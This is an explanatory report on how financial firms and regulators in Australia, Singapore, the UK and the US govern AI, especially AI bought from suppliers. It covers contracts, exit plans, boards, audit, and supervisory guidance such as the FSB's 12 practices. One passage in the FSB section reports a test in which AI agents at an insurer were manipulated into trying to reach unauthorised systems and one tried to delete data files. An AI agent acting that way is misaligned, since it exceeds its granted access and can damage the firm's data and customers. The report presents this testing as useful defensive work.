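A firm can usually investigate a strange result from a model it built, because it has the training data, the code and often the developers, but for AI it buys, it may have only a login and a user manual. ASIC accepts that buying can bring significant benefits, especially to smaller licensees that lack the resources or skills to build models. But licensees remain responsible for what they outsource, including AI they can't examine.

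### What the buyer can't see or control

Suppose a small lender buys a model that predicts defaults. If the supplier won't say whose loans it used to train the model, the lender can't tell whether many of those borrowers were like its own customers. If the supplier also keeps the method secret, the lender will struggle to predict where the model might fail or to explain a refusal to an applicant.

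The supplier usually controls updates too, so a lender may validate a model in March and be using a different version by June. When Licensee A's supplier recalibrated its default scores, the licensee had no time to test the change thoroughly.

Buyers may also know little about fourth parties, which are their suppliers' own suppliers. A company that sells a tool for summarising complaints may rent the language model inside it from a second company, which runs the model on a third company's cloud. The buyer has a contract only with the first company. APRA found that as AI becomes embedded in software, platforms and developer tools, firms can lose track of the foundation models, training data and fourth parties behind a product. They are then less able to assess the product's performance, bias, resilience and security for themselves.

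### How much firms buy, and from whom

Suppliers had developed the models in only 30% of the use cases in ASIC's sample, but four of the 23 licensees had bought all of their models and another nine had bought at least half.

In the UK, third parties supplied 17% of firms' AI use cases in 2022 and 33% in 2024, according to the Bank of England. The 2024 share was highest in human resources (65%) and in risk and compliance (64%), so the departments that oversee a firm's other models were among those most reliant on suppliers. The overall share had reached 39% by 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

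The increase was larger among the systems that firms rated as most important. Third parties supplied 35% of high-materiality systems in 2024 and 53% in 2026. About 7% of all systems were high-materiality in 2026, and third parties supplied 39% of all systems. This means that about 9.5% of third-party systems were high-materiality, compared with 5.4% of those that firms built themselves. The two rates were nearly equal in 2024. A few respondents may account for much of the change, because the ten firms with the most AI had 43% of all systems in the 2026 survey.

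Firms say they understand bought AI less well. In 2024, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, which the Bank of England attributed largely to third-party models. In 2026, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own, according to Wraight. The surveys used different wording, so these figures don't show whether understanding has improved. Most respondents (81%) said they relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

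The surveys also measured how concentrated the suppliers were. In 2024 the regulators asked firms to name their top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The three largest in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The figure for models had been 18% in 2022. In 2026 the three largest cloud and computing providers held 79% of the relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT.

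These percentages count relationships, so a bank that uses a model for occasional research counts as much as one that runs its claims department on it. They can also miss dependence on fourth parties, the companies that supply a firm's suppliers. If a lender buys a complaints summariser, a document reader and a chatbot from three suppliers that all use the same language model, its records will show three suppliers, but a failure of that model could stop all three tools.

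### Two licensees and their suppliers

ASIC described one licensee that had bought most of its models and could not name the AI technique behind every model. The licensee complained that suppliers were "hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature" because of concerns about intellectual property. This licensee, mentioned earlier, gave ASIC no supplier policy and no documented process for checking bought models, though it described how it judged whether they were accurate and fit for purpose.

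Another licensee applied the same governance principles to bought models as to its own. It required suppliers to prove that their models had been independently validated, and it validated each model internally before use. Its service agreements were to cover backups and disaster recovery. It expected suppliers to notify it of model changes and regularly share performance results, and it had a process for considering fourth-party risks.

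ASIC did not report how often suppliers met these demands. The second licensee may have had more bargaining power, or suppliers with less to hide. Either would partly excuse the first licensee for not knowing the techniques, but not for the missing documents, because a firm can write down how it will test a model without a supplier's permission.

### From purchase to exit

A firm has the most leverage over a supplier before it signs the contract. It can ask what data the supplier used, who validated the model, where it performs badly and which other companies the service depends on. If the supplier refuses to answer, the firm can choose another product or use this one only for low-risk work. Judging the answers is harder. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA, after dealing with about 140 firms in 2025, said it was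 a "challenge" for them to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk frameworks.

The firm should then validate the product on its own data, even if the supplier's tests were honest. Suppose a fraud detector flags 90% of fraudulent insurance claims and 1% of genuine ones. The supplier tested it on 10,000 claims, half of them fraudulent, and it flagged 4,500 fraudulent claims and 50 genuine ones. The supplier can truthfully advertise that 99% of flagged claims were fraudulent.

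An insurer that receives 20,000 claims a year, 1% of them fraudulent, would get a very different result. The detector would flag 180 of the 200 fraudulent claims and 198 of the 19,800 genuine ones, so more than half of the claims it flagged would be genuine. The insurer could discover this by running the detector on old claims, without knowing how it works.

This kind of testing can show how a model treats the cases in the test, but a firm that can't inspect the model has less basis for predicting how it will treat unusual cases. In the 2026 UK survey, the governance difficulty respondents named most often was applying model risk management to suppliers' models (54%).

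APRA found that supplier contracts often had not kept up with how firms were using AI, and it saw little evidence of specific terms on the four subjects in the table. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Contract term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Right to audit | The supplier announces that it has fixed a biased model, and the lender can't examine the evidence |
| Notice of model updates and deviations | A new version refuses more applicants before the lender has tested it |
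| Notice of incidents | The supplier discovers a data leak on Monday, and the insurer learns of it from a newspaper on Friday |
| Notice of changes to data handling | The supplier moves documents overseas, and the insurer keeps telling customers that they stay in the country |

APRA examined Australian firms, so its findings may not apply in the UK. But if British contracts are similar, the 81% of firms that rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts are less protected than they appear.

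The details of a contract term matter too. If a lender needs three weeks to validate a new version of a model but its contract provides only one week's notice, the lender will use the new version for two weeks before it has finished validating it. It could avoid this by negotiating longer notice or the right to stay on the old version until validation is complete.

Once the product is in use, the supplier's performance reports are helpful but may describe an average across customers. A supplier with 50 customers of equal size could truthfully report 98% accuracy while one of them was getting 80%. The buyer therefore needs to do its own monitoring, for instance by running the same test documents through the product every week.

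The test must include enough documents to distinguish a real change in the error rate from chance. Suppose a tool that reads incomes from payslips normally makes errors on 2% of documents, and an update raises the rate to 5%. With 100 test documents, the lender would expect five errors instead of two, but an unchanged tool whose output varies between runs would also make five or more errors about one week in twenty. With 1,000 documents, the lender would expect 50 errors instead of 20, a difference far too large to be chance.

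Finally, the firm needs a way to manage without the supplier. APRA found that few institutions had demonstrated robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace critical AI providers, although some relied heavily on a single provider for several uses. It expects institutions to have credible fallback processes wherever AI supports critical operations.

Suppose an insurer uses AI from a supplier to sort 1,200 claims documents a day, and plans to have staff take over if it fails. At four minutes per document, sorting would take 80 staff hours a day, or about 11 people's work. If only three employees still know how to do it, they could sort about 340 documents a day, and the backlog would reach about 8,600 after ten working days. The insurer could discover this in a one-day rehearsal, even if its written plan said only "revert to manual processing" and looked adequate.

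Switching to another supplier also takes preparation. The firm may have to rewrite its prompts, reconnect its systems and validate the new product. It should check that the replacement doesn't depend on the same model or cloud provider as the product it replaces.

### Better testing and shared failures

For many small firms, a bought model is probably better than anything they could build. A lender that makes 500 loans a year with a 2% default rate has only ten defaults a year to learn from. A supplier that pools data from 200 such lenders has 2,000. The supplier can also afford specialist testers, and when one customer finds a fault, it can fix the fault for everyone.

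The same arrangement lets one fault affect every firm. For example, if ten lenders each build their own default model, and each model independently has a 4% chance of a serious fault in any year, the chance that at least five lenders have one in the same year is about one in 46,000. If all ten instead buy the same better-tested model, with a 1% chance of a serious fault, each lender is a quarter as likely to have one. But the chance that at least five have one in the same year rises to one in 100, because any fault would affect all ten.

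Each lender would be right to buy the shared model, but together they would make a widespread failure much more likely. Customers would also lose some protection. If one lender's model wrongly refuses an applicant, they can normally try another lender, but that won't help if both use the same model. In practice the difference would be smaller than in the example, because firms that build their own models often use similar data and methods.

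US government auditors have warned of systemic risk if too many institutions rely on similar models or providers, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). Among UK firms in the 2026 survey, 40% rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

techUK, a trade body for technology companies, argues that British financial firms don't need to own their technology as long as they have control and choice, Wraight reports. That is a reasonable standard, and few firms could realistically own all of it. But a firm that has never tested an exit doesn't know how much choice it has.

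### What one firm can't fix by contract

A firm's contract with a supplier can't reduce other firms' dependence on that supplier. The firm generally doesn't know who all the other customers are or what they would do in an emergency. Its exit plan might work if it were the only firm leaving but fail if 100 firms tried to move to the same alternative provider in one week.

A contract also does not directly bind fourth parties, the supplier's own suppliers. The buyer can require its supplier to pass the terms on, but a small software company may have no more power over a large model developer than the buyer does. If the system fails, a right to compensation also won't get that week's claims paid.

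Common standards could help firms that lack bargaining power. According to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), the Bank of England recommended minimum standards for third-party AI providers after discussions with firms in late 2025. A small lender could then rely on disclosures that it could not have negotiated itself, though it would still have to test the product on its own customers.

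UK regulators can also directly oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical third parties, whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. In July 2026 the Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

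The regime is a sensible response to shared dependence, but it only partly covers AI. None of the nine is a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although the large cloud companies also sell access to models. Regulators oversee only specific services, and they focus on resilience. A supplier could meet that standard by keeping a model running, even if the model treated some borrowers unfairly. The AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA set up with industry in 2025, is studying concentration among model providers, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

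In the United States, supervisors' powers over a supplier depend on whether it serves banks or credit unions. The three federal bank regulators can examine certain services that suppliers perform for banks as if the banks performed them on their own premises. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2025 that the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) can review how a credit union manages its suppliers but can't examine the suppliers' services in the same way.

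Credit unions typically lack the resources to develop AI themselves. NCUA officials told GAO that credit unions use third-party models for tasks such as loan decisions, risk management and customer support. NCUA therefore supervises some of the institutions that most need outside suppliers, but it is the regulator with the weakest powers over those suppliers.

In 2015 and again in 2025, GAO asked Congress to consider closing this gap. The NCUA's chairman responded that the power could reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions. The NCUA still lacked the power in 2026, when a House bill proposed to grant it, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*.

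According to The Credit Union Connection, the Defense Credit Union Council, a trade body, argues that the bill would duplicate examinations, raise costs and reduce competition because smaller suppliers could not handle the burden. The objection about competition deserves weight, because losing small suppliers would leave more firms relying on the same few suppliers, and the failure of any one of them would do more harm.

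But the present arrangement also has drawbacks. American Banker's *NCUA has a regulatory blind spot. Congress must act to eliminate it*, an opinion article, describes an incident in which suppliers refused for several days to tell the NCUA how many credit unions were affected. Other federal regulators couldn't help, because the product served only credit unions. A narrower law could require suppliers to give the NCUA a list of their credit union customers and report incidents promptly. That would cost small suppliers much less than full examinations, but it would not let the NCUA check whether a supplier's lending model works.

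## Boards, risk teams and internal audit

A firm can refuse a supplier's model, or withdraw one it already uses, only if someone has the authority to do so and knows enough to recognise when it is necessary. The board, the risk team and internal audit each need a different part of that authority and knowledge.

### What each body must be able to do

If a lender wants an AI agent to agree payment holidays with borrowers in difficulty, the board has to decide what risks the lender will accept, though it doesn't need to know in detail how the agent works. A usable limit might let the agent defer payments of up to $2,000 and require managers to suspend it if reviewers find more than 2% of its decisions wrong in any month. A statement such as "We have a low appetite for AI risk" is too vague to enforce. The board must also be able to challenge managers, for instance by asking why the limit is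 2% and what happens to borrowers the agent wrongly turns down.

The risk team needs the power to stop the launch or change its terms. It might find that nobody has tested the agent on borrowers who mention an illness, and insist that staff handle those cases. If the error rate later reaches 3%, the team must be able to have the agent switched off even if the head of lending objects.

Internal audit checks whether the controls worked. An auditor could take 60 decisions from the log of a lender's AI agent, confirm that none exceeded $2,000, and compare the date when errors passed the 2% limit with the date when the agent stopped. If the agent ran for another three weeks, the lender did not enforce the limit.

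Australian directors must act with reasonable care and diligence, and ASIC considers that this duty covers the company's use of AI. ASIC also wants directors to know how much they themselves rely on AI-generated information. A director who reads an AI summary of a 300-page board pack could miss the one paragraph about an AI agent's errors.

### Three types of governance

ASIC sorted licensees' governance into three broad types. The least mature licensees, which it called "latent", had not considered AI risks and had few or no formal arrangements for them. Those in the middle used their existing frameworks and left much of the decision-making to individual business lines. The most mature had a central strategy and clear ownership. Some licensees fell between types, and ASIC did not publish how many licensees were in each.

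Someone reading a firm's documents could tell the types apart roughly as follows.

| Document | Latent | Existing frameworks, decentralised | Central strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | None | Separate proposals from business lines | States what the firm wants from AI and what skills and systems it needs |
| Risk appetite statement | AI not considered | AI treated as part of existing risk types | AI named explicitly |
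| Record of who is responsible | Nobody named for AI | Owners for each model or business unit, sometimes no senior executive overall | Ownership across the firm, including an AI committee |
| Policies | General ones, such as IT policy | Existing ones for well-established AI, perhaps with ethics principles | AI policies from design to retirement |

The first two types, latent and decentralised, can be hard to tell apart because firms of either type may hand over the same general risk policy. They differ in whether anyone decided that the policy was good enough for AI. Some licensees told ASIC they had considered this, but ASIC could not tell whether others had made a deliberate choice. A dated paper or committee minute comparing the policy with the firm's AI uses would show that the choice was deliberate.

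Decentralised governance can work if the existing frameworks are sound and the firm has thought about its strategy and risk appetite. But some licensees had added policies one at a time as problems arose, which left their AI rules spread across several documents. Several of the Singapore banks dealt with this by compiling the relevant policies into a central guide, according to *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*.

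### Central committees or business lines

Seven of the 23 licensees ASIC reviewed had or were setting up an AI committee or council. The better committees brought together executives from different functions and had clear authority to make decisions about AI. Others met infrequently and had poorly defined mandates.

A committee that rarely meets may be unable to do its job even if its members are capable. If a firm proposes ten new uses of AI a month and its committee meets for two hours every quarter, the committee has four minutes for each proposal. It will have to approve most of them without close review or delay them.

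The forums that MAS saw at some banks in Singapore had a narrower task. They set a consistent framework for AI risk, kept the bank's requirements up to date, and evaluated only uses that needed input from several functions. Existing control teams kept their roles. Members typically came from data, risk, legal, compliance, technology, audit and the business. Including auditors lets them learn about planned uses early, but if they vote to approve a use, they may later have to audit their own decision. MAS did not report how many banks had such forums or how often a forum rejected a proposal.

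The best argument for central control is that some risks are visible only from the centre. Three business lines may each sensibly buy from the same supplier without noticing that the firm now depends on it. A central team can also share scarce specialists and apply one standard to every business line, and its members' bonuses don't depend on launching on time. ASIC warned that firms are more likely to overlook their legal obligations when they make decisions about AI without involving their risk and compliance teams.

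Supporters of ownership by business lines can reply that the people who run a process know best how it goes wrong. A claims manager, for example, knows that customers often send photographs of the wrong car, and a central committee might never think to test for that. Ownership also makes the manager who benefits from a tool responsible for its failures, whereas a manager can blame the committee if it approved the tool.

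Delay can also cost a bank money. If a new fraud detector would save it £40,000 a week, a 13-week wait for approval costs £520,000. UK firms told the Bank of England at roundtables in late 2025 that cautious risk teams and traditional validation methods were slowing deployment, according to RegAlert. Yet participants broadly supported the PRA's approach, and several said its policy on model risk management helped, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*. Their complaint therefore seems to be more about how risk teams apply the rules than about the rules themselves. It is also hard to judge from outside, because a delay alone doesn't show whether the risk team was holding back a good model or a bad one.

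ASIC's report does not settle the dispute, although it associates central governance with the most mature licensees. ASIC treated central ownership as one sign of maturity, so the most mature licensees were bound to be centralised. It also did not test whether those licensees' customers fared better.

A division of labour similar to the Singapore banks' is probably best for most firms. Business lines would own each use of AI and answer for its results, while a committee would set common standards and decide on the few uses with the highest risk. A lender with three AI tools and one risk manager hardly needs a committee, but it still needs someone outside the business line who can block a use.

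### What boards hear and understand

The better licensees in ASIC's review reported regularly to the board or one of its committees on AI risk as a whole. Others reported occasionally on some of the risks, or not at all. Partial reporting can mislead a board more than no reporting. For example, directors who receive a quarterly paper on the firm's new chatbot may assume they are overseeing all its AI, even if the model used to decide who gets a loan has never been on the agenda.

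Eighteen months after ASIC's report, APRA found that boards at large institutions were strongly interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI's risks. APRA also criticised an "overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries" and found that boards had not sufficiently examined risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations.

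Even an accurate supplier presentation can be a poor basis for oversight, because the supplier chooses the examples, has a product to sell, and may know little about how the firm will use it. A director won't learn from a faultless demonstration of a claims assistant how it handles a claim in broken English, or how the insurer would cope if the assistant stopped working during a flood.

APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set direction and challenge managers, which takes much less expertise than building a model. A director with no technical training can ask how many customers the model refused last month, how many of those refusals staff later reversed, and what would make management switch the model off. But the director must know enough to recognise a bad answer, such as a high accuracy figure for a model that catches no fraud.

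Banks in MAS's review planned to train senior executives as well as staff. Training should help, but attendance figures are weak evidence that it has helped. Board minutes are better evidence because they can show whether directors asked for more information, sent a proposal back or changed a limit.

### Who is accountable

In 2024, 84% of UK firms using AI told the Bank of England and the FCA that they had someone accountable for their AI framework. That person may be responsible for ensuring the firm has a complete set of policies, but not for how a particular model affects customers.

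The survey also asked who was accountable for each use of AI and its outputs. Among firms using AI or planning to, 72% named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business users. Most firms named three or more people or bodies.

Several people can sensibly share responsibility for a model if each has a different part of it. A developer might answer for the code, a lending manager for how staff use the model's scores, and an executive for the decision to keep the model running. Problems arise when it is unclear who answers for a fault. If defaults rise because the lending manager has begun using the model for a new type of loan, the developer can say the code is unchanged, and the manager can say the model is the developer's responsibility. A firm can test its arrangements by asking each of them separately who would switch the model off.

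The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named managers answerable for parts of a firm's business, and regulators can penalise those who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The FCA considers that using AI does not reduce this accountability, even when the firm has outsourced the system, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026). But the regime has no specific role for AI, so responsibility for the same claims tool could fall to the head of operations at one insurer and the head of claims at another.

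Lawyers disagree about how clear the regime is. LawFuel reports that governance and accountability was one of three main subjects of the FCA's October 2026 paper on good and poor practice. In the opinion article *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a law firm partner, argues that the paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects. A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), expects the regime to stay as it is, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has consulted on 12 sound practices for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

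Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. That makes sense where AI produces far more than people can read. An accountable executive can cut the volume, fund better tests or withdraw the tool, none of which a reviewer can do. But the executive won't catch a mistake in one customer's letter, so firms still need human review where a single mistake could do serious harm.

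Accountability also does little good if the accountable person doesn't know what is happening. ASIC asks firms whether accountable people get the reporting they need. If an executive's monthly report shows only cost savings, the regulator can still hold that executive responsible for failures, but the executive has little information to use in protecting customers.

### Whether risk and audit teams can assess AI

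Many of the internal audit and risk teams that APRA examined lacked the skills and specialist tools to assess AI, and often checked it after it was already in use. The gap was widest for agents, automated decisions and AI-written code.

Automated decisions, AI agents and AI-written code each remove something that auditors are used to having. An auditor can read a loan officer's notes and ask for the reasons behind a decision, but an automated decision may leave only a score. When an agent does the work, the auditor needs a log of its actions, and the skill to read it, as well as the finished file. An employee who accepted AI-written code may be unable to explain why it works.

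Auditors need their own tools as much as they need skills. An auditor who must ask the development team to extract the data and run the tests is relying on the people being audited. A small firm with two auditors can't easily employ a specialist, but it could hire one from outside for a few weeks a year to examine its riskiest models.

APRA also found that firms often split their checks between teams. Suppose a privacy team approves a tool for summarising hardship calls on condition that it receives no health details. The validation team tests the tool on complete transcripts and finds that it reports illnesses reliably. The tool has passed both checks, but nobody has tested the version that will go into use, which can't report illnesses. APRA expects firms to integrate these checks.

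Weak audit teams would matter more if supervisors came to depend on them. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports that risk managers warn the US is substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. A bank's own auditors may be less frank with its board if they expect examiners to rely on what they write. APRA's findings concern Australian firms, so they don't show whether American auditors have the skills for this larger role.

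### Structures on paper and in operation

Most of the institutions APRA examined recognised that its existing standards applied to AI, but few had put governance into practice. APRA saw a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology". A firm that does this can truthfully report that its controls cover AI, even if nobody has adapted them to models that may be biased or change their behaviour.

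Surveys mostly record how many governance structures firms have. In 2024, over half of the UK firms reported having at least nine of 16 listed AI-specific frameworks, controls and processes. Twelve of ASIC's licensees had written some of Australia's eight AI ethics principles into their policies and procedures, though some of these references were as vague as the fairness policies.

Law firms now advise their clients to prepare stronger evidence. Ropes & Gray tells firms to be able to show how their AI governance operates in practice. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* lists what a firm should be able to prove, including who owns a process, what approvals it obtained before launch, and how it monitors performance and escalates problems. These records are necessary, but an approval form shows only that somebody signed it. Three other kinds of record would reveal more:

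- **Uses refused or withdrawn.** The record should give the reason and show that the use actually stopped. Proposals that the committee sent back for changes count too.
- **Limits breached and acted on.** The record should show when the breach began, who learned of it and when, and what they did. Raising the limit after each breach is not a good sign.
- **Audit findings closed.** The auditor should have retested the control before closing the finding. If managers can close findings themselves, the number closed means little.

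A committee that would turn down one typical proposal in 20 has about a 5% chance of approving 60 in a row. A committee with that record may be approving proposals without proper scrutiny, or staff may be dropping weak proposals before they reach it. Early drafts and emails with the risk team would help an examiner tell which. Regulators should avoid setting a target for refusals, since a committee could meet it by rejecting a few trivial tools.

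Neither ASIC nor APRA published counts of refusals, breaches or closed findings, so their reviews are much better evidence of which structures firms lack than of how well existing structures work.

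## Whether oversight is catching up with use, and how supervisors have responded

ASIC compared the maturity of each licensee's AI governance with the nature and scale of its AI use to see whether governance was keeping up. A firm's controls can improve and still fall behind if its use of AI grows faster. ASIC expected the heaviest users to have the most mature governance, but the results were mixed.

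### ASIC's comparison

| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant AI use | 2 licensees (governance lagged) | 8 licensees (broadly aligned) |
| Low AI use | 9 licensees (broadly aligned) | 4 licensees (governance led) |

Heavy users did tend to have better governance. Eight of the ten had mature arrangements, compared with four of the 13 light users.

Governance was broadly aligned with use at 17 of the 23 licensees, but nine of the 17 had no specific AI governance and were aligned only because they used little AI. Those nine and the two licensees whose governance lagged their use, nearly half of the total, had less mature governance. If the nine expanded their use of AI without changing anything else, the number of licensees with lagging governance would rise from two to 11.

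The two laggards had begun using AI that affected consumers without systematically considering its challenges or changing their existing frameworks, which had weaknesses. Neither was using or developing generative AI, so a supervisor who looked for weak governance only among firms using it would have missed both. The eight heavy users with mature governance had 18 of the 22 generative AI uses in operation and 23 of the 26 in development.

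ASIC inferred that the four licensees whose governance was ahead of their use of AI were adopting it slowly on purpose, after thoroughly assessing the risks. That may be right, but a firm can also use little AI because its data are poor or few of its tasks suit the technology.

Fourteen licensees planned to use more AI. Thirteen of them were planning to strengthen their governance or had begun to, but only one appeared to have strengthened it beforehand.

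The order matters because licensees did not always apply updated policies to models already in use. If a lender launches five uses of AI a month from January and finishes its new governance rules at the end of September, it will have launched 45 uses under the old rules, and it may never apply the new ones to some of them.

Firms have a reasonable case for writing their rules while they start to use AI, because a firm that writes all its rules first will probably get some wrong. But it could start with uses that can do little harm, and leave loan decisions until the rules are ready.

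### Larger firms and later evidence

APRA found in late 2025 that governance had not matured as fast as AI use at the large institutions it examined. All were adopting AI, and they were moving from internal productivity tools to applications that deal with customers. Many were trialling or introducing AI to sort insurance claims, process loan applications or interact with customers. Two years earlier, most AI uses in ASIC's review did not interact directly with consumers.

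The two firms that lagged in ASIC's review were both relatively small, while APRA drew its sample from the largest banks, insurers and pension trustees. A firm's size therefore does not guarantee that its oversight has kept up with its use of AI.

The two Australian regulators examined different samples and looked for different things, so their reviews do not show that oversight got worse between the two. ASIC was concerned with harm to consumers, whereas APRA also examined cyber security and dependence on suppliers. A bank with well-monitored lending models could have satisfied ASIC but fallen short of APRA's expectations because it had never tested how it would replace its main AI provider.

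The gap can also grow while oversight improves a lot. If a bank had full controls on 40 of its 50 uses of AI in 2023 and on 150 of 300 in 2025, the number of fully controlled uses would have almost quadrupled. But their share would have fallen from 80% to 50%, and the number of uses without full controls would have risen from 10 to 150.

The repeated UK surveys come closest to measuring change over time. Both the share of respondents using AI and the share of AI supplied by third parties have risen since 2022, though the set of respondents changed between surveys.

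The published survey figures provide much less evidence about whether controls kept pace. The main governance figure from 2024 is the share of firms with someone accountable for their AI framework, and the main figure from 2026 is the share with firmwide policies, principles or standards. The two measure different things, so they can't show a trend.

The 2026 survey does show a gap between policies and monitoring at a single date. Of the 105 firms that completed it, about 99 had policies but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, so at least 45 or so had policies without monitoring. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), describes a gap between what organisations attest to and what an independent assessor observes. EthicAI sells such assessments, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this gap, but ASIC's licensee with the incomplete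 register is an example of it.

Regulators would learn more if they asked the same firms in each survey what percentage of their AI systems they had validated and monitored in the past year. Firms could still exaggerate, but almost every firm already answers yes to a yes-or-no question about policies, so regulators will soon learn nothing from asking it.

### Australia relies on existing standards

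In 2024, ASIC supported the Australian government's plan for mandatory guardrails on AI in high-risk settings, which would have covered testing, transparency and accountability. It also told licensees not to wait for the guardrails, because their existing duties applied whatever technology they used. In December 2025, the government's National AI Plan dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws.

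Four months later, APRA also created no new rules, but warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and pursue enforcement where appropriate, if an institution failed to manage AI risks in proportion to its size and complexity. It planned further reviews of individual institutions, more thematic work and engagement with AI suppliers. It was still considering whether it needed new policy.

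Supervisors can address many problems with AI under existing standards. APRA's standard on operational risk, CPS 230, has applied since July 2025 and requires institutions to keep critical operations running through disruptions. An insurer that relies on AI to process claims and has no workable fallback could breach it, and APRA could then act without a rule specific to AI. The standard is less useful when a supervisor thinks a firm has tested a model for bias too rarely, because the firm can reply that it was never told how often to test.

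### Singapore writes more down

MAS gave firms more detail and much more time. It studied the banks in mid-2024, published its paper that December, and proposed guidelines in November 2025. In March 2026 it announced a toolkit written with the industry, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Tan reports that respondents to the consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026.

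MAS's guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all types of AI. They are not law, but MAS can take a firm's departure from them into account when it assesses how risky the firm is.

The last of MAS's requirements apply from October 2028, more than four years after it studied the banks. According to Digital Policy Alert, they include the rules on capability and life-cycle controls. Boards must therefore oversee AI risk a year before MAS expects firms to have all the skills needed for good oversight. A firm that waits until 2028 to hire people who can test its AI will struggle to meet the earlier requirements.

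In November 2026 MAS added to this work by announcing plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help firms establish an AI agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said many institutions had not yet set terms or channels for agents to use their services. If a customer's agent asks a bank to transfer money, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and how much the customer has allowed it to spend, and guidelines on how the bank controls its own models don't address this.

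### The UK keeps its existing rules

The FCA has said it does not plan extra regulations for AI. It relies on rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a lender's chatbot wrongly tells a borrower in difficulty that no help is available, the FCA can ask whether the lender met that duty, just as it could if an employee had given the wrong answer.

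In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that it thought exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do. It also called for stress tests of how firms would cope with an AI-driven market shock.

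The authorities have since done some of what the committee wanted, but they have not changed their position on new rules. In its reply, the Bank pointed to the AI Consortium's study of concentration among model providers. The Treasury designated its first critical third parties in July, and the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October, within the committee's deadline. Rundle's criticism of the examples suggests that they are not the clear guidance the committee had in mind.

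### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB consulted on its 12 practices in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) sets them out. Four apply to the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management, and adapting as the technology changes. The other eight apply to each use of AI and include assessing its risk, choosing suitable technology, human oversight, and managing suppliers.

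Under the practice on explainability, firms should understand how their AI reaches its results, favour explainable models where appropriate, and add controls where they can't see how a model works. The lender in ASIC's review with the "black box" default model did none of these things until it replaced the model.

The final version has more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third parties than the consultation draft. In one case study, a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. These findings are a good reason to test what an agent can be made to do as well as how well it does its job.

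The FSB's practices are voluntary. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), notes that FSB decisions create no legal rights or obligations. According to Orrick, the FSB also said in June that it had not developed the practices to address risks from frontier models, but that some of them would help.

The FSB's sound practices may still affect firms through their supervisors. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the June draft, predicts that the practices will influence supervision and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. A supervisor can ask a bank why it departs from an international practice, and a bank with no answer will probably change something. But a practice such as "regularly test" AI doesn't specify whether to test weekly or once a year,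 and in the Australian reviews this frequency was what separated good monitoring from bad.

The resemblance between the FSB's practices and MAS's guidelines is not strong evidence that the two bodies reached the same view independently. MAS's Ho Hern Shin heads the FSB's work on AI, according to a letter to the FSB from GFMA (2026), a global trade association for financial markets.

### The United States steps back

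On 17 April 2026 the US bank agencies issued new guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement about the models banks use to detect money laundering. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with many complex models may need it too.

SR 26-2 narrows the definition of a model. The 2011 definition covered quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The new one covers only "complex" methods, no longer mentions mathematical theories, and expressly excludes simple arithmetic such as a spreadsheet calculation. The agencies do not define "complex", so two banks could reasonably classify the same four-variable regression differently.

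Banks also have more discretion over how they check models. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the timing and frequency of validation depend on the model's purpose, method and changes. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers extra controls, such as limits on use. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may be enough to list it, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it material.

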